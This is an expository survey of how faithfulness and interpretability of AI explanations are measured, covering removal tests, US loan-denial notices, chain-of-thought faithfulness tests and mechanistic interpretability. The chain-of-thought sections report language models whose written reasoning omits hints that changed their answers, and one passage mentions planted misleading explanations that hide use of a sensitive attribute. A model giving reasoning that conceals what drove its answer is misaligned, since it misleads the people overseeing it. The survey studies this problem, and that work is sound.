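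Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, obtained a known ranking in another way. They started with a logistic regression, for which the correct attribution of a feature is its value times its weight, and then shuffled these correct explanations among a growing share of the cases. A good measure should give steadily worse scores as that share grows. Of the three measures tested, only ablation did, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. PGI moved up and down, and bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were assigned to the wrong cases.

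Barr and colleagues also compared the measures on five datasets and concluded that there was little consensus. Their appendix suggests more agreement than that. On each dataset, ablation and PGI picked the same top three explanations in the same order. Bottleneck distance was the outlier. It scores an explanation by its similarity to the other candidates, so if most candidates are bad, a bad one will probably score best, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge.

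PGI has its own weakness. The researcher must choose how many top features to disturb, and this choice can change the ranking even though there is no theoretical basis for making it. On a collection of emails with 57 features, Barr and colleagues compared versions of one attribution method that start from different reference inputs. One version came first when they disturbed up to 11 features, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond 41.

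### Padding an explanation

A notice that lists all four factors gets perfect scores on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because removing all four loses all 9.5 points and keeping all four loses none. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for graph networks in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. If a network never gives two different inputs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of its prediction for a graph is the entire graph. People learn nothing from this explanation because it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

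They also proved that several popular removal measures are unaffected by padding. Suppose the lender's model doesn't use the applicant's phone number. Adding it to the notice "utilization, delinquency" leaves comprehensiveness at 7, because removing an unused feature changes nothing. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the named items at random. With one item deleted, the average fall is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 for the original notice and (4 + 3 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.3 for the padded one. In their experiment, enlarging explanations from 30% to 90% of the top-ranked connections raised an older measure slightly, from 18 to 21 on a scale of 100, and lowered theirs from 54 to 34.

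The same paper compared three networks that supply their own explanations and found that their ranking depended on how the researchers altered the rest of the graph. For example, one network led another 81 to 78 under one rule but trailed it 82 to 84 under a second. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proofs. The absolute scores may be even less informative, since Azzolin and colleagues cite *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that such networks can seem more faithful to random parts of a graph than to their own explanations.

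### Inputs unlike anything in training

All removal measures also rely on altered images that are unlike any in the network's training data. When a photograph has a hundred gray dots, the network's confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance which way of replacing pixels will avoid this problem.

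The choice of replacement value also affects which features seem important, because removal tests favor parts of the input that are far from that value, according to *GInX-Eval* (2023). Suppose a lender "removes" income by setting it to the average. For an applicant with an average income, this changes nothing, so income appears not to matter, even though a higher income might have got her the loan.

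Sometimes removal makes sense but retention does not. In *PowerGraph* (2024), a collection of simulated failures in electrical grids, the explanations mark the lines that tripped during a cascade. A researcher can delete those lines and run the model on the rest of the grid. But the tripped lines alone are not a power grid, so *PowerGraph* uses only the removal measure.

Retraining is one way to avoid giving a network strange inputs. In a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers erase the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and train a new network on the result. The new network has been trained on images with erased pixels, so if its accuracy drops sharply, the pixels must have contained information that it could not get elsewhere. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it takes a lot of computation and can only score a method as a whole, not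 a single explanation. ROAR also tests a different network from the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a faithful explanation will rank that one highly, but removing it will not reduce the retrained network's accuracy because that network can use the other, so the faithful explanation will look wrong.

Other checks don't rely on removal. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and separately trained a network on random labels, to see whether the saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. But a method could pass by responding to every change in the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Formal requirements have the same limit.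 Tomsett and colleagues mention that giving every pixel the same importance satisfies several of the proposed axioms for attributions.

### What the law on loan denials settles

If an explanation's purpose has to settle what faithfulness leaves open, a setting with written rules should show how much it can settle. Shanklin and colleagues chose one such setting, the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit.

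The law requires some kind of faithfulness. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says the reasons in a lender's notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, and letting lenders cite a harmless factor in place of the real one would defeat that aim. A 2026 rule removed the regulation's effects test, which covered neutral policies with discriminatory results, but kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their finances and correct errors in their records.

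The choice of reference applicant depends partly on these purposes. Suppose a model adds 1 point to the log-odds for every 10 percentage points of debt ratio and 1 for every late payment, and a rejected applicant has a ratio of 45% and two late payments. If we compare her with an excellent borrower who has a ratio of 10% and no late payments, her debt accounts for 3.5 points and her late payments for 2. If we compare her with someone who barely qualified, with a ratio of 35% and no late payments, her debt accounts for 1 point and her late payments for 2, so the main reason changes from debt to late payments.

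Shanklin and colleagues argue for using a borrower who barely qualified as the reference, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, although its published illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One supports Shanklin and colleagues' choice, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. A reference near the borderline better suits the purposes of the notice, but the rules do not require one.

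The law gives less guidance on factors that act in combination. In the first loan example, a notice based on the Shapley shares lists delinquency and inquiries. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that fixing utilization alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than fixing either listed factor alone. If a clerk had entered the wrong utilization, the notice would not prompt the applicant to look for the mistake. And if approval required the score to fall by 6 points, an applicant who fixed both listed problems would lower it by only 5.5 and be refused again, while one who fixed utilization and delinquency would lower it by 7 and get the loan.

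This seems to favor ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone, but that rule can also fail. Suppose a different model adds a 4-point penalty if an applicant has a short history, high utilization, or both. If she has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the rule attributes none of it to either factor, and the notice might mention neither. The Shapley method would attribute 2 points to each. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes give reasons for each approach but no rule for choosing between them. They examine only which comparisons to use for these notices, and leave how to define success and combine results for later work.

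A lender can choose among measures after seeing which one gives its notices the best score. Azzolin and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a bank could certify its explanations as faithful while withholding the settings behind the score. The danger is greater if the bank wants to hide something. For a 2026 study, Azzolin and colleagues planted misleading explanations in graph networks, and explanations of this kind can also conceal the use of a sensitive attribute. An auditor should therefore ask the lender to fix the reference applicant, the number of reasons and the treatment of combinations before anyone computes a score.

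## Explanations of language models, from stated reasoning to internal mechanisms

When a lender asks a language model to decide on a loan, the model can give reasons afterwards or write out its reasoning step by step before it answers (a chain of thought). Researchers disagree about what such a text has to do to be faithful, and their tests conflict, even though an explanation in sentences seems more definite than a bare list of features. A bare list doesn't express a definite claim, which is why a lender can choose among measures.

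### Three tests of written reasoning

Suppose a language model approves an applicant, but denies her when the prompt also contains the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should turn this one down." When it denies her, it writes: "The applicant missed a payment in March, which suggests that she may default. Deny."

A hint test checks whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what changed its answer. The researcher added the manager's opinion to the prompt and saw the decision reverse, so she knows the opinion mattered. The stated reasoning fails the test because it doesn't mention the opinion.

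An alteration test checks whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researcher keeps the application and the manager's opinion but replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the model now approves the loan, the reasoning contributed to the denial and passes the test.

A prediction test checks whether people who read the text can predict the model's answers to related questions. This is forward simulation with the model's own words as the explanation. If the researcher asks what the model would decide without the manager's opinion, a reader will wrongly say "deny", because the missed payment is still on file. If the researcher removes the missed payment instead, the reader will say "approve" and may well be right. The result depends on which questions the researcher picks.

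Suppose the model had written "The branch manager wants a denial, so deny," and still denied the loan when dots replaced this sentence. The sentence passes the hint test and lets the reader predict what would happen without the manager's opinion. It fails the alteration test because replacing it does not change the decision. That is an odd reason to call it unfaithful, since a report of a decision can be true without having helped cause it.

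### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied hint tests to chains of thought. For example, they suggested an answer in the prompt or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The chains of thought rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the models' answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model may not recognize such a pattern, in which case it shouldn't be expected to report it.

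In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including other people's opinions and answers placed in a question's metadata. They reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints only 39% of the time.

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* tested 12 open-weight models in early 2026 on 498 questions, using five of those six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Three classifiers judged the same texts from these cases. The first, a list of 38 search patterns such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the texts that matched no pattern, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4,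 judged that 69.7% of the texts treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

The disagreement was greatest for hints that gave someone's opinion. The patterns and panel together accepted 97.3% of these texts and Claude accepted 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but two judges who said yes that often would agree on about 53.7% by chance. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only

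κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

The patterns and panel accepted 883 texts that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that they rejected. A text can mention a hint without admitting that the answer depended on it, for example by noting that a professor suggests option B and then arguing for B on other grounds. The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

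Which classifier is better depends on who reads the text. A mention of the manager's opinion is enough for a supervisor who wants to know that it was in the prompt, but an applicant who wants to appeal has to know that the denial depended on that opinion.

Many reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user, so the result of a faithfulness check also depends on which text the researcher uses. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that the chain of thought may be more faithful than the answer. Someone who sees only the answer may therefore get a less accurate account of what influenced it.

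### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered a model's stated reasoning to test whether the model's answer depended on it. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, replaced all of it with dots, or reworded its beginning. In the first three tests, the reasoning counts as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Rewording should preserve the meaning, so in that test a changed answer counts against the reasoning.

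Parcalabescu and Frank give an example of the inserted-mistake test in which a model is asked what 3! equals. The researcher changes the model's reasoning to "1x2x3 = 8", and the model still answers 6. The test counts the reasoning as unfaithful because the model ignored it. But a model that can work out 3! from the question alone does not need the written reasoning. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, written reasoning improved performance only slightly in the experiments of Lanham and colleagues, so their tests could not show whether the models relied on the reasoning or on the question.

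*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on 16 models that were at the frontier in March 2026. The models judged the sentiment of short texts and solved math problems. Researchers removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, presented each sentence alone, and shuffled the order. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did better, but producing more reasoning was not enough. Grok-4 scored only 1.4% on sentiment in its reasoning mode, lower than without it.

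"Decorative" may be too harsh. If a text mentions the missed payment twice, removing either sentence leaves the other, so neither is necessary, but the answer may still depend on at least one of them being there. The previous section described the same difficulty with a penalty that applied for a short history, high utilization, or both. A test has to remove all the sentences at once to show that the model didn't need the text, because removing them one at a time can show only that no single sentence was needed.

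The experiment also reverses how sufficiency is usually interpreted. A highlight scores well if the marked words alone support the answer, but a chain of thought scores worse if a single sentence does, because each step of real sequential reasoning should depend on the others. Each rule suits what it measures, but a researcher who applied the highlight rule to single reasoning steps would prefer the wrong models.

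### The same texts under different tests

In the loan example, one text failed the hint test and passed the alteration test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this is common. They gave three small models questions from three collections. Each prompt hinted at an answer by saying that a Stanford professor favored it, giving it in metadata, or marking it with black squares. In every combination of model, collection and hint, at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test.

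They then replaced the failed texts with dots. In many combinations, more than 20% of these texts passed because the answer changed. The share reached 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares, and 72% in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B.

Zaman and Srivastava also used a test by Tutek and colleagues that alters the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning, then ask it to answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step described something the model's parameters contributed to the answer. The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the eligible texts passed in every collection and with every hint. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the test that replaced the text with dots and worse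 on this one.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls these two kinds of faithfulness contextual and parametric, and concludes that they are related but asymmetric. It also warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve it on another.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a text that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text omits most of what influenced a network. This is a good defense when the text omits one of many small influences. It is weaker here because the hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so leaving out the hint matters as much as leaving the postal code out of the lender's notice.

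They offer two kinds of evidence. First, they sampled many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For Gemma with the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% with 16 texts. For the other small models it stayed below 50%, and with the other two hints more samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase for the professor's opinion as a sign of incompleteness. But if each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 texts would also be high:

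1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

Most users read only one text, and in that case 87% of them would see no mention.

The second kind of evidence is stronger. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives prompt x and reasoning c. Zaman and Srivastava split the hint's influence into two effects:

direct effect = p(prompt with hint, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

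indirect effect = p(original prompt, reasoning written after the hint) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

Suppose the probability starts at 20%. Changing only the prompt raises it to 35%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points, and changing only the reasoning raises it to 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models and all three collections, even though the texts did not mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such texts are not purely rationalizations written after the answer is settled.

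This shows that the text helped cause the answer, but not that it reveals why the model gave that answer. A loan officer might hear the manager's opinion, write a one-sided memo about the missed payment, and then decide based on the memo. The memo would have a large indirect effect on the decision, but its readers would not learn of the manager's influence.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

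Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that the tests available when they wrote did not measure faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but these tests only compare the model's outputs on specially designed inputs. The outputs can agree even if the answer and the explanation come from different processes, which may not even share parameters. They call this agreement self-consistency and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

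They also ran eight existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of texts that counted as faithful on one task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Reasoning cut short | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Mistake inserted | 58 | 18 | 0 |
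| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 |
| Reasoning reworded | 47 | 71 | 100 |

The chat version looks more faithful than the original on two tests and less faithful on the other three. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, keeps the same answer whatever the researchers change, so it scores perfectly on tests where the answer should stay the same and zero on tests where it should change. These scores measure how sensitive GPT-2's answers are to the changes, and would be the same if its explanations were nonsense.

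Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns. The score is 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite. If the missed payment contributed most to the denial but the applicant's job contributed most to the explanation, the score will be low. Parcalabescu and Frank present the measure as a step toward the model's internals, but say that it, too, measures self-consistency. It is also doubtful that a true explanation must score high. "Your income and savings were fine, but you missed a payment" might be true, but its wording would depend on facts that hardly affected the decision, which could lower the score.

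One way to answer the objection is to create models whose reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava gave one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other, and a good test should be able to tell which is which, where guessing would be right half the time.

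No test beat guessing on all four tasks for both models. On the fact questions, replacing the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 28% for Gemma 2 9B. Rewording, the most reliable method, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task. No test was significantly better than guessing on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Some of the failures may come from the false information rather than the tests. For example, the models seem not to have absorbed it in the task on analogies between capital cities. Still, the experiment on balance supports Parcalabescu and Frank's doubts.

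The version of the prediction test in this experiment favored the faithful explanation in at most 8% of cases. It measured

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is how often another model predicts the answer. Both explanations imply that Rihanna is not a singer, so they usually tie. A related question would separate them. Someone who has read "she is a researcher" will predict "no" if asked whether Rihanna is a lawyer, and someone who has read "she is a lawyer" will predict "yes".

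*Position* (2026) describes a way to construct related questions from a model's stated reasoning. The researcher changes the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the model's new answer is the one the reasoning implies. The paper accepts that such tests measure self-consistency and proposes training models to be more self-consistent. In the loan example, the researcher would remove the missed payment but would have no reason to remove the manager's opinion, which the reasoning never mentions. Questions built this way can therefore fail to reveal the most important omission.

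How much Parcalabescu and Frank's objection matters depends on what the explanation claims. Agreement between outputs cannot confirm a claim about the steps inside the model, just as a sorted list cannot show which of two sorting programs produced it. But if the explanation claims only that the applicant would have been approved without the missed payment, running the model on the changed application is enough to show whether that is true.

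### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers who want to describe the steps have to open the network. Many call their work mechanistic interpretability, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the term has four uses:

- In the narrow technical use, the research must find causal mechanisms that lead from the network's input toward its output through its internal representations.
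- In the broad technical use, any description of a network's internals counts.
- In the narrow cultural use, the work must come from a particular community, which grew out of research on AI safety.
- In the broad cultural use, the term covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Each use requires different evidence. Finding that a unit is usually active when a text is about money is enough for the broad technical use, but the narrow technical use also requires evidence that the unit affects the output. The narrow cultural use depends on who wrote the paper.

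Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a causal mechanism is the induction head. When a language model processes "ABABA", certain parts of the network find an earlier "A" and retrieve what came after it, which helps the model predict "B". Some researchers would not accept this as a complete mechanistic explanation because they require an unbroken causal path from input to output, including how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved "B" into a prediction. This stricter definition excludes most early work in the field.

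*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also adopts a strict definition, requiring explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A chatbot is a larger system that runs the network repeatedly, picks a word each time, and may use search engines or other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify reading a chain of thought as explaining the system. By their definition, written reasoning is not a mechanistic explanation, even if it passes every test of faithfulness. They acknowledge that the field focuses on networks by historical accident, and that people interact with systems.

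An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes causes and effects, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" is an ontic explanation, but it leaves out the steps. "The metal rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" cites a law instead of a mechanism. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them.

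An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it is wrong. Lee and colleagues add that the result should come from a targeted test or intervention. They doubt that heat maps and pictures of network components meet this standard, because these often help researchers form intuitions without committing them to a claim.

The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can see whether a "feature" inside a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. They argue that if an explanation predicts the network's activity at every layer, including after interventions, it would take a miracle for it to be badly wrong. They admit that the statistical tests researchers currently run may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

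They also define faithfulness by more than outputs, calling an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's, layer by layer.

### Changing a part and checking the prediction

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activity inside a network represents something. The activity must carry information about that thing, the network must use that information, and changing the activity must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing.

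Suppose a researcher claims that one unit in the lender's network detects the combination of a short history and high utilization, and adds 4 to the log-odds of default when it does. To check for information, she measures whether the unit is active for the right applicants. To check for use, she switches it off and sees whether the score falls. To check for misrepresentation, she switches it on for an applicant without the combination and sees whether the score rises as if the applicant had it. Here are some invented results:

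| Applicant | Intervention | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilization | unit off | −4 | −3.8 |
| Short history only | unit off | 0 | −0.1 |
| Delinquency only | unit off | 0 | −1.5 |
| No marks | unit on | +4 | +3.7 |

If she decided in advance to allow errors of up to 0.5, three results support the claim, but the result for the applicant with a delinquency refutes it and shows that the unit also does something else. A researcher who had tested only applicants with the combination would have reported a success.

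Lee and colleagues argue that many current mechanistic claims have this fault, which they call being non-specific. Other claims are inconsistent because the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs. A claim can also be underdetermined if several features seem to influence a behavior and the evidence doesn't show which one causes it.

Much of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers used one to identify a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalize to ordinary web text. Such tools sometimes work well, though. Strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's code on tasks that required them.

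Lee and colleagues use a translation example to show that an intervention can succeed without settling what a model component represents. English "the doctor" does not indicate gender, but Spanish requires a choice between *el* and *la*. Suppose a neuron causes the model to choose the masculine *el*, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from the profession, or just "male". Switching it off has the same effect in both cases. Determining whether the neuron is evidence of bias requires inputs that separate being male from being a doctor, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

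### A correct mechanism that nobody can follow

A complete causal account of a neural network can be accurate and still give people no understanding, as Geiger and colleagues pointed out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's calculations for one input its "straightforward explanation". This record amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. It seems to meet all four of their conditions, because it concerns only the network, refers to quantities that are really in it, leaves no gaps, and would be refuted by a single wrong number.

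If the only correct account of a network is a complete numerical record of its computation, whether the network is interpretable depends on the criterion. The record is perfectly faithful, but it would persuade only people who trust the computer that checked it. A large network is not simulatable, because nobody could step through the record in reasonable time. It is also not decomposable as long as the numbers have no intuitive meaning. If researchers correctly labeled a million parts, the network would become decomposable but would still be impossible to simulate. The record does not affect algorithmic transparency, because it does not show whether training would converge.

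Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, the network is not interpretable until someone presents it in terms that a person understands. But the record could still do better than a readable summary in their experiments. An auditor who could not follow the record might use a program to search it for the influence of postal codes and catch discrimination that the summary had left out.

Researchers hope to replace such records with short descriptions in familiar concepts. But a network may also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand however well someone explained them. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's weak principle of explanatory optimism is the assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behavior, and their strong principle is that people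 can understand all of it. They offer no arguments for either principle and invite others to prove or refute them.

The principles also leave "understandable" loosely defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people sufficient time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. They suggest that an explanation should be relatively short, for instance with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If the length grew with the square root of that number, a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation with a million steps. At ten seconds per step, reading it would take a person about 116 days without sleep. The network could satisfy explanatory optimism and still fail Lipton's requirement that a person can work through the model in reasonable time.

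## Whether interpretability needs a definition at all

Researchers who test explanations often reach opposite verdicts because they mean different things by "interpretability". Some computer scientists and philosophers recommend agreeing on definitions before running more tests, while others think the field could manage without the word.

### The argument for defining first

The argument has three steps:

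1. A test measures something only if the researcher has said what she wants to measure.
2. "Interpretable" names several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.
3. A result about one property therefore does not carry over to another.

If this is right, nobody can test whether a model is interpretable without first fixing a sense of the word, as Lipton demanded.

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people explain a model to make it understandable, so their explanations have no well-defined goal until they know what understanding a model means. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the attribution method LIME as an example. LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm serves as the definition of importance, and by that definition LIME can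 never highlight the wrong features.

Scientists have often measured things before they could define them. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. This was reasonable because water boiled at nearly the same reading each time, and two good thermometers in the same bath roughly agreed. Measures of faithfulness often rank the same explanations in different orders, so it is risky to rely on them before defining interpretability.

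The second step faces a different objection, which is that separate properties can have a common cause. Vocabulary and arithmetic are different skills, but pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other, and many psychologists attribute this to a general ability. In the simplest version of this idea,

correlation between two tests = λ₁ × λ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the tests' own correlations with the common factor. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the tests have a correlation of 0.56 with each other, so a good result on one is evidence about the other. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest a candidate for such a factor when they propose to define interpretability in terms of understanding, though they accept that no unified picture may result.

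Researchers have measured only a few correlations between different measures of faithfulness, and between people's ratings of explanations and how much those explanations helped them. The results are discouraging. Perhaps the most important correlation, between faithfulness scores and success at real tasks, is still largely unknown. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, researchers often optimize these scores without checking whether the two are related.

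The third step is true only if nothing links the two properties. If a model is reliable, people who can predict its outputs will also decide well with its help, so a result about simulatability carries over to usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend treating every such link as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who wants to score explanations by sparsity would first have to show that sparsity helps people with the task.

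The more modest argument that remains is that researchers should say what their test measures, and that they need evidence before they apply the result to anything else. They can do both without defining "interpretability".

### Krishnan's proposal to test for the goal

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Replacing it with "understandable" does not help because, as Pedeferri (2021) explains in a summary of the paper, people might want to understand the prediction, the computation that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. A causal account of a network does not justify its answer, just as a report on someone's neurons does not give her reasons for an opinion. Krishnan adds that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a proposed formal definition captures it.

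Her second argument matters more for testing. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Those who call the lack of interpretability "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook other solutions. A lender worried about sex discrimination could test for it without explaining the model, by submitting every application twice with only the applicant's sex changed and counting how many decisions change.

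Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, reasons similarly about medicine. On this view, a model's opacity is a problem only so far as it interferes with making sure that the model works beyond the data it was built from, or with helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Grote examines one alternative to explanation called reliabilism, the view that a good track record can be enough to justify relying on something.

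*Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li et al., 2021) builds on Krishnan's argument but keeps the explanation methods. It compares them to X-rays and heart monitors, which don't give a doctor a general understanding of a patient's health but are each useful for a well-defined problem. In the paper's example, a data scientist suspects that an object detector recognizes tennis rackets by the people holding them. She should first check whether simpler tools can settle the question. If they can't, she should choose some explanation methods and test them on this fault.

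Here she could probably settle the question with a simpler tool, by collecting pictures of rackets with nobody in them and counting how many the detector misses. A simpler tool will often be enough, because a suspicion precise enough for testing an explanation method is usually precise enough for testing the model.

Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Interpretability may be valuable for its own sake. Even if it is only a means, it may be an all-purpose means, like money. People want money for what it buys, but they would be unwise to ignore it and pursue each purchase separately. The comparison depends on how useful interpretability is, though, and in Haag's synthesis explanations provided very little benefit beyond the AI's predictions.

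Krishnan is also more cautious than her title suggests. Pedeferri quotes her as saying that the paper does not make a "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher on explaining and understanding

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) agree that the terms are confused, but respond by defining them. Their most surprising claim is that neural networks are already explainable, no matter how complex.

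Erasmus and colleagues start from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. On the deductive-nomological account, people explain an event by deducing it from the facts of the case and at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has put a magnet near it and magnets attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace this law with ten more detailed laws that together imply it. The deduction would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction, so it would still explain the movement. They make the same argument for accounts that rely on statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms.

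They apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms into four categories of breast density. The network matched expert assessments in 77% of cases. A researcher can explain one classification by listing the pixel values and the network's weights, then deducing which class is most probable. Hardly anyone would understand this explanation. Understanding an explanation depends partly on the person, so complexity can prevent understanding without preventing explanation.

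Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. The result is a second explanation, and its relation to the first can vary in three ways.

An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the statement of what is being explained. Suppose an explanation says that a variable v is relevant to the tissue classification. A researcher who learns that v stands for radiologically white tissue can replace v with that phrase throughout. An interpretation is partial if it leaves some part unchanged, for instance if the researcher explains the same classification from different premises or finds a shorter deduction.

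An interpretation is local if it covers only some of what the original explanation covers, and global if it covers all of it. For example, Newton's law of gravitation explains the forces between all 28 pairs of planets in the solar system. A local version restricted to Earth explains only the 7 forces between Earth and the other planets.

An approximative interpretation replaces the network f with a more understandable function g that has similar outputs. One measure of the difference is

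∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.

An isomorphic interpretation keeps the content and changes only the form. This can help because people may understand a sentence in one language but not its exact translation into another. Decision trees can approximate a neural network arbitrarily closely, but trees that copy useful networks tend to be very large.

Each of these distinctions implies something to check:

| Interpretation | What a researcher has to check |
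|---|---|
| Total | There is a good reason to put the new terms in place of the old ones |
| Partial | The new version still explains the same output, or still follows from the same premises |
| Global | The new explanation holds for every input that the original covered |
| Local | The new explanation holds within its stated range, and the original covered that range |
| Approximative | The outputs differ by no more than a stated amount |
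| Isomorphic | The two versions are exactly equivalent, which requires a proof |

The checks can conflict if a researcher chooses the wrong range. Erasmus and colleagues mention a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The rule "the output equals the input" is exact for positive numbers, but over the range from −1 to 1, the integral above is 4/3 for this rule and only 1/6 for the rule "the output is always ½". A global test would therefore favor a rule that ignores the input over one that is exact for all the inputs it is meant to cover.

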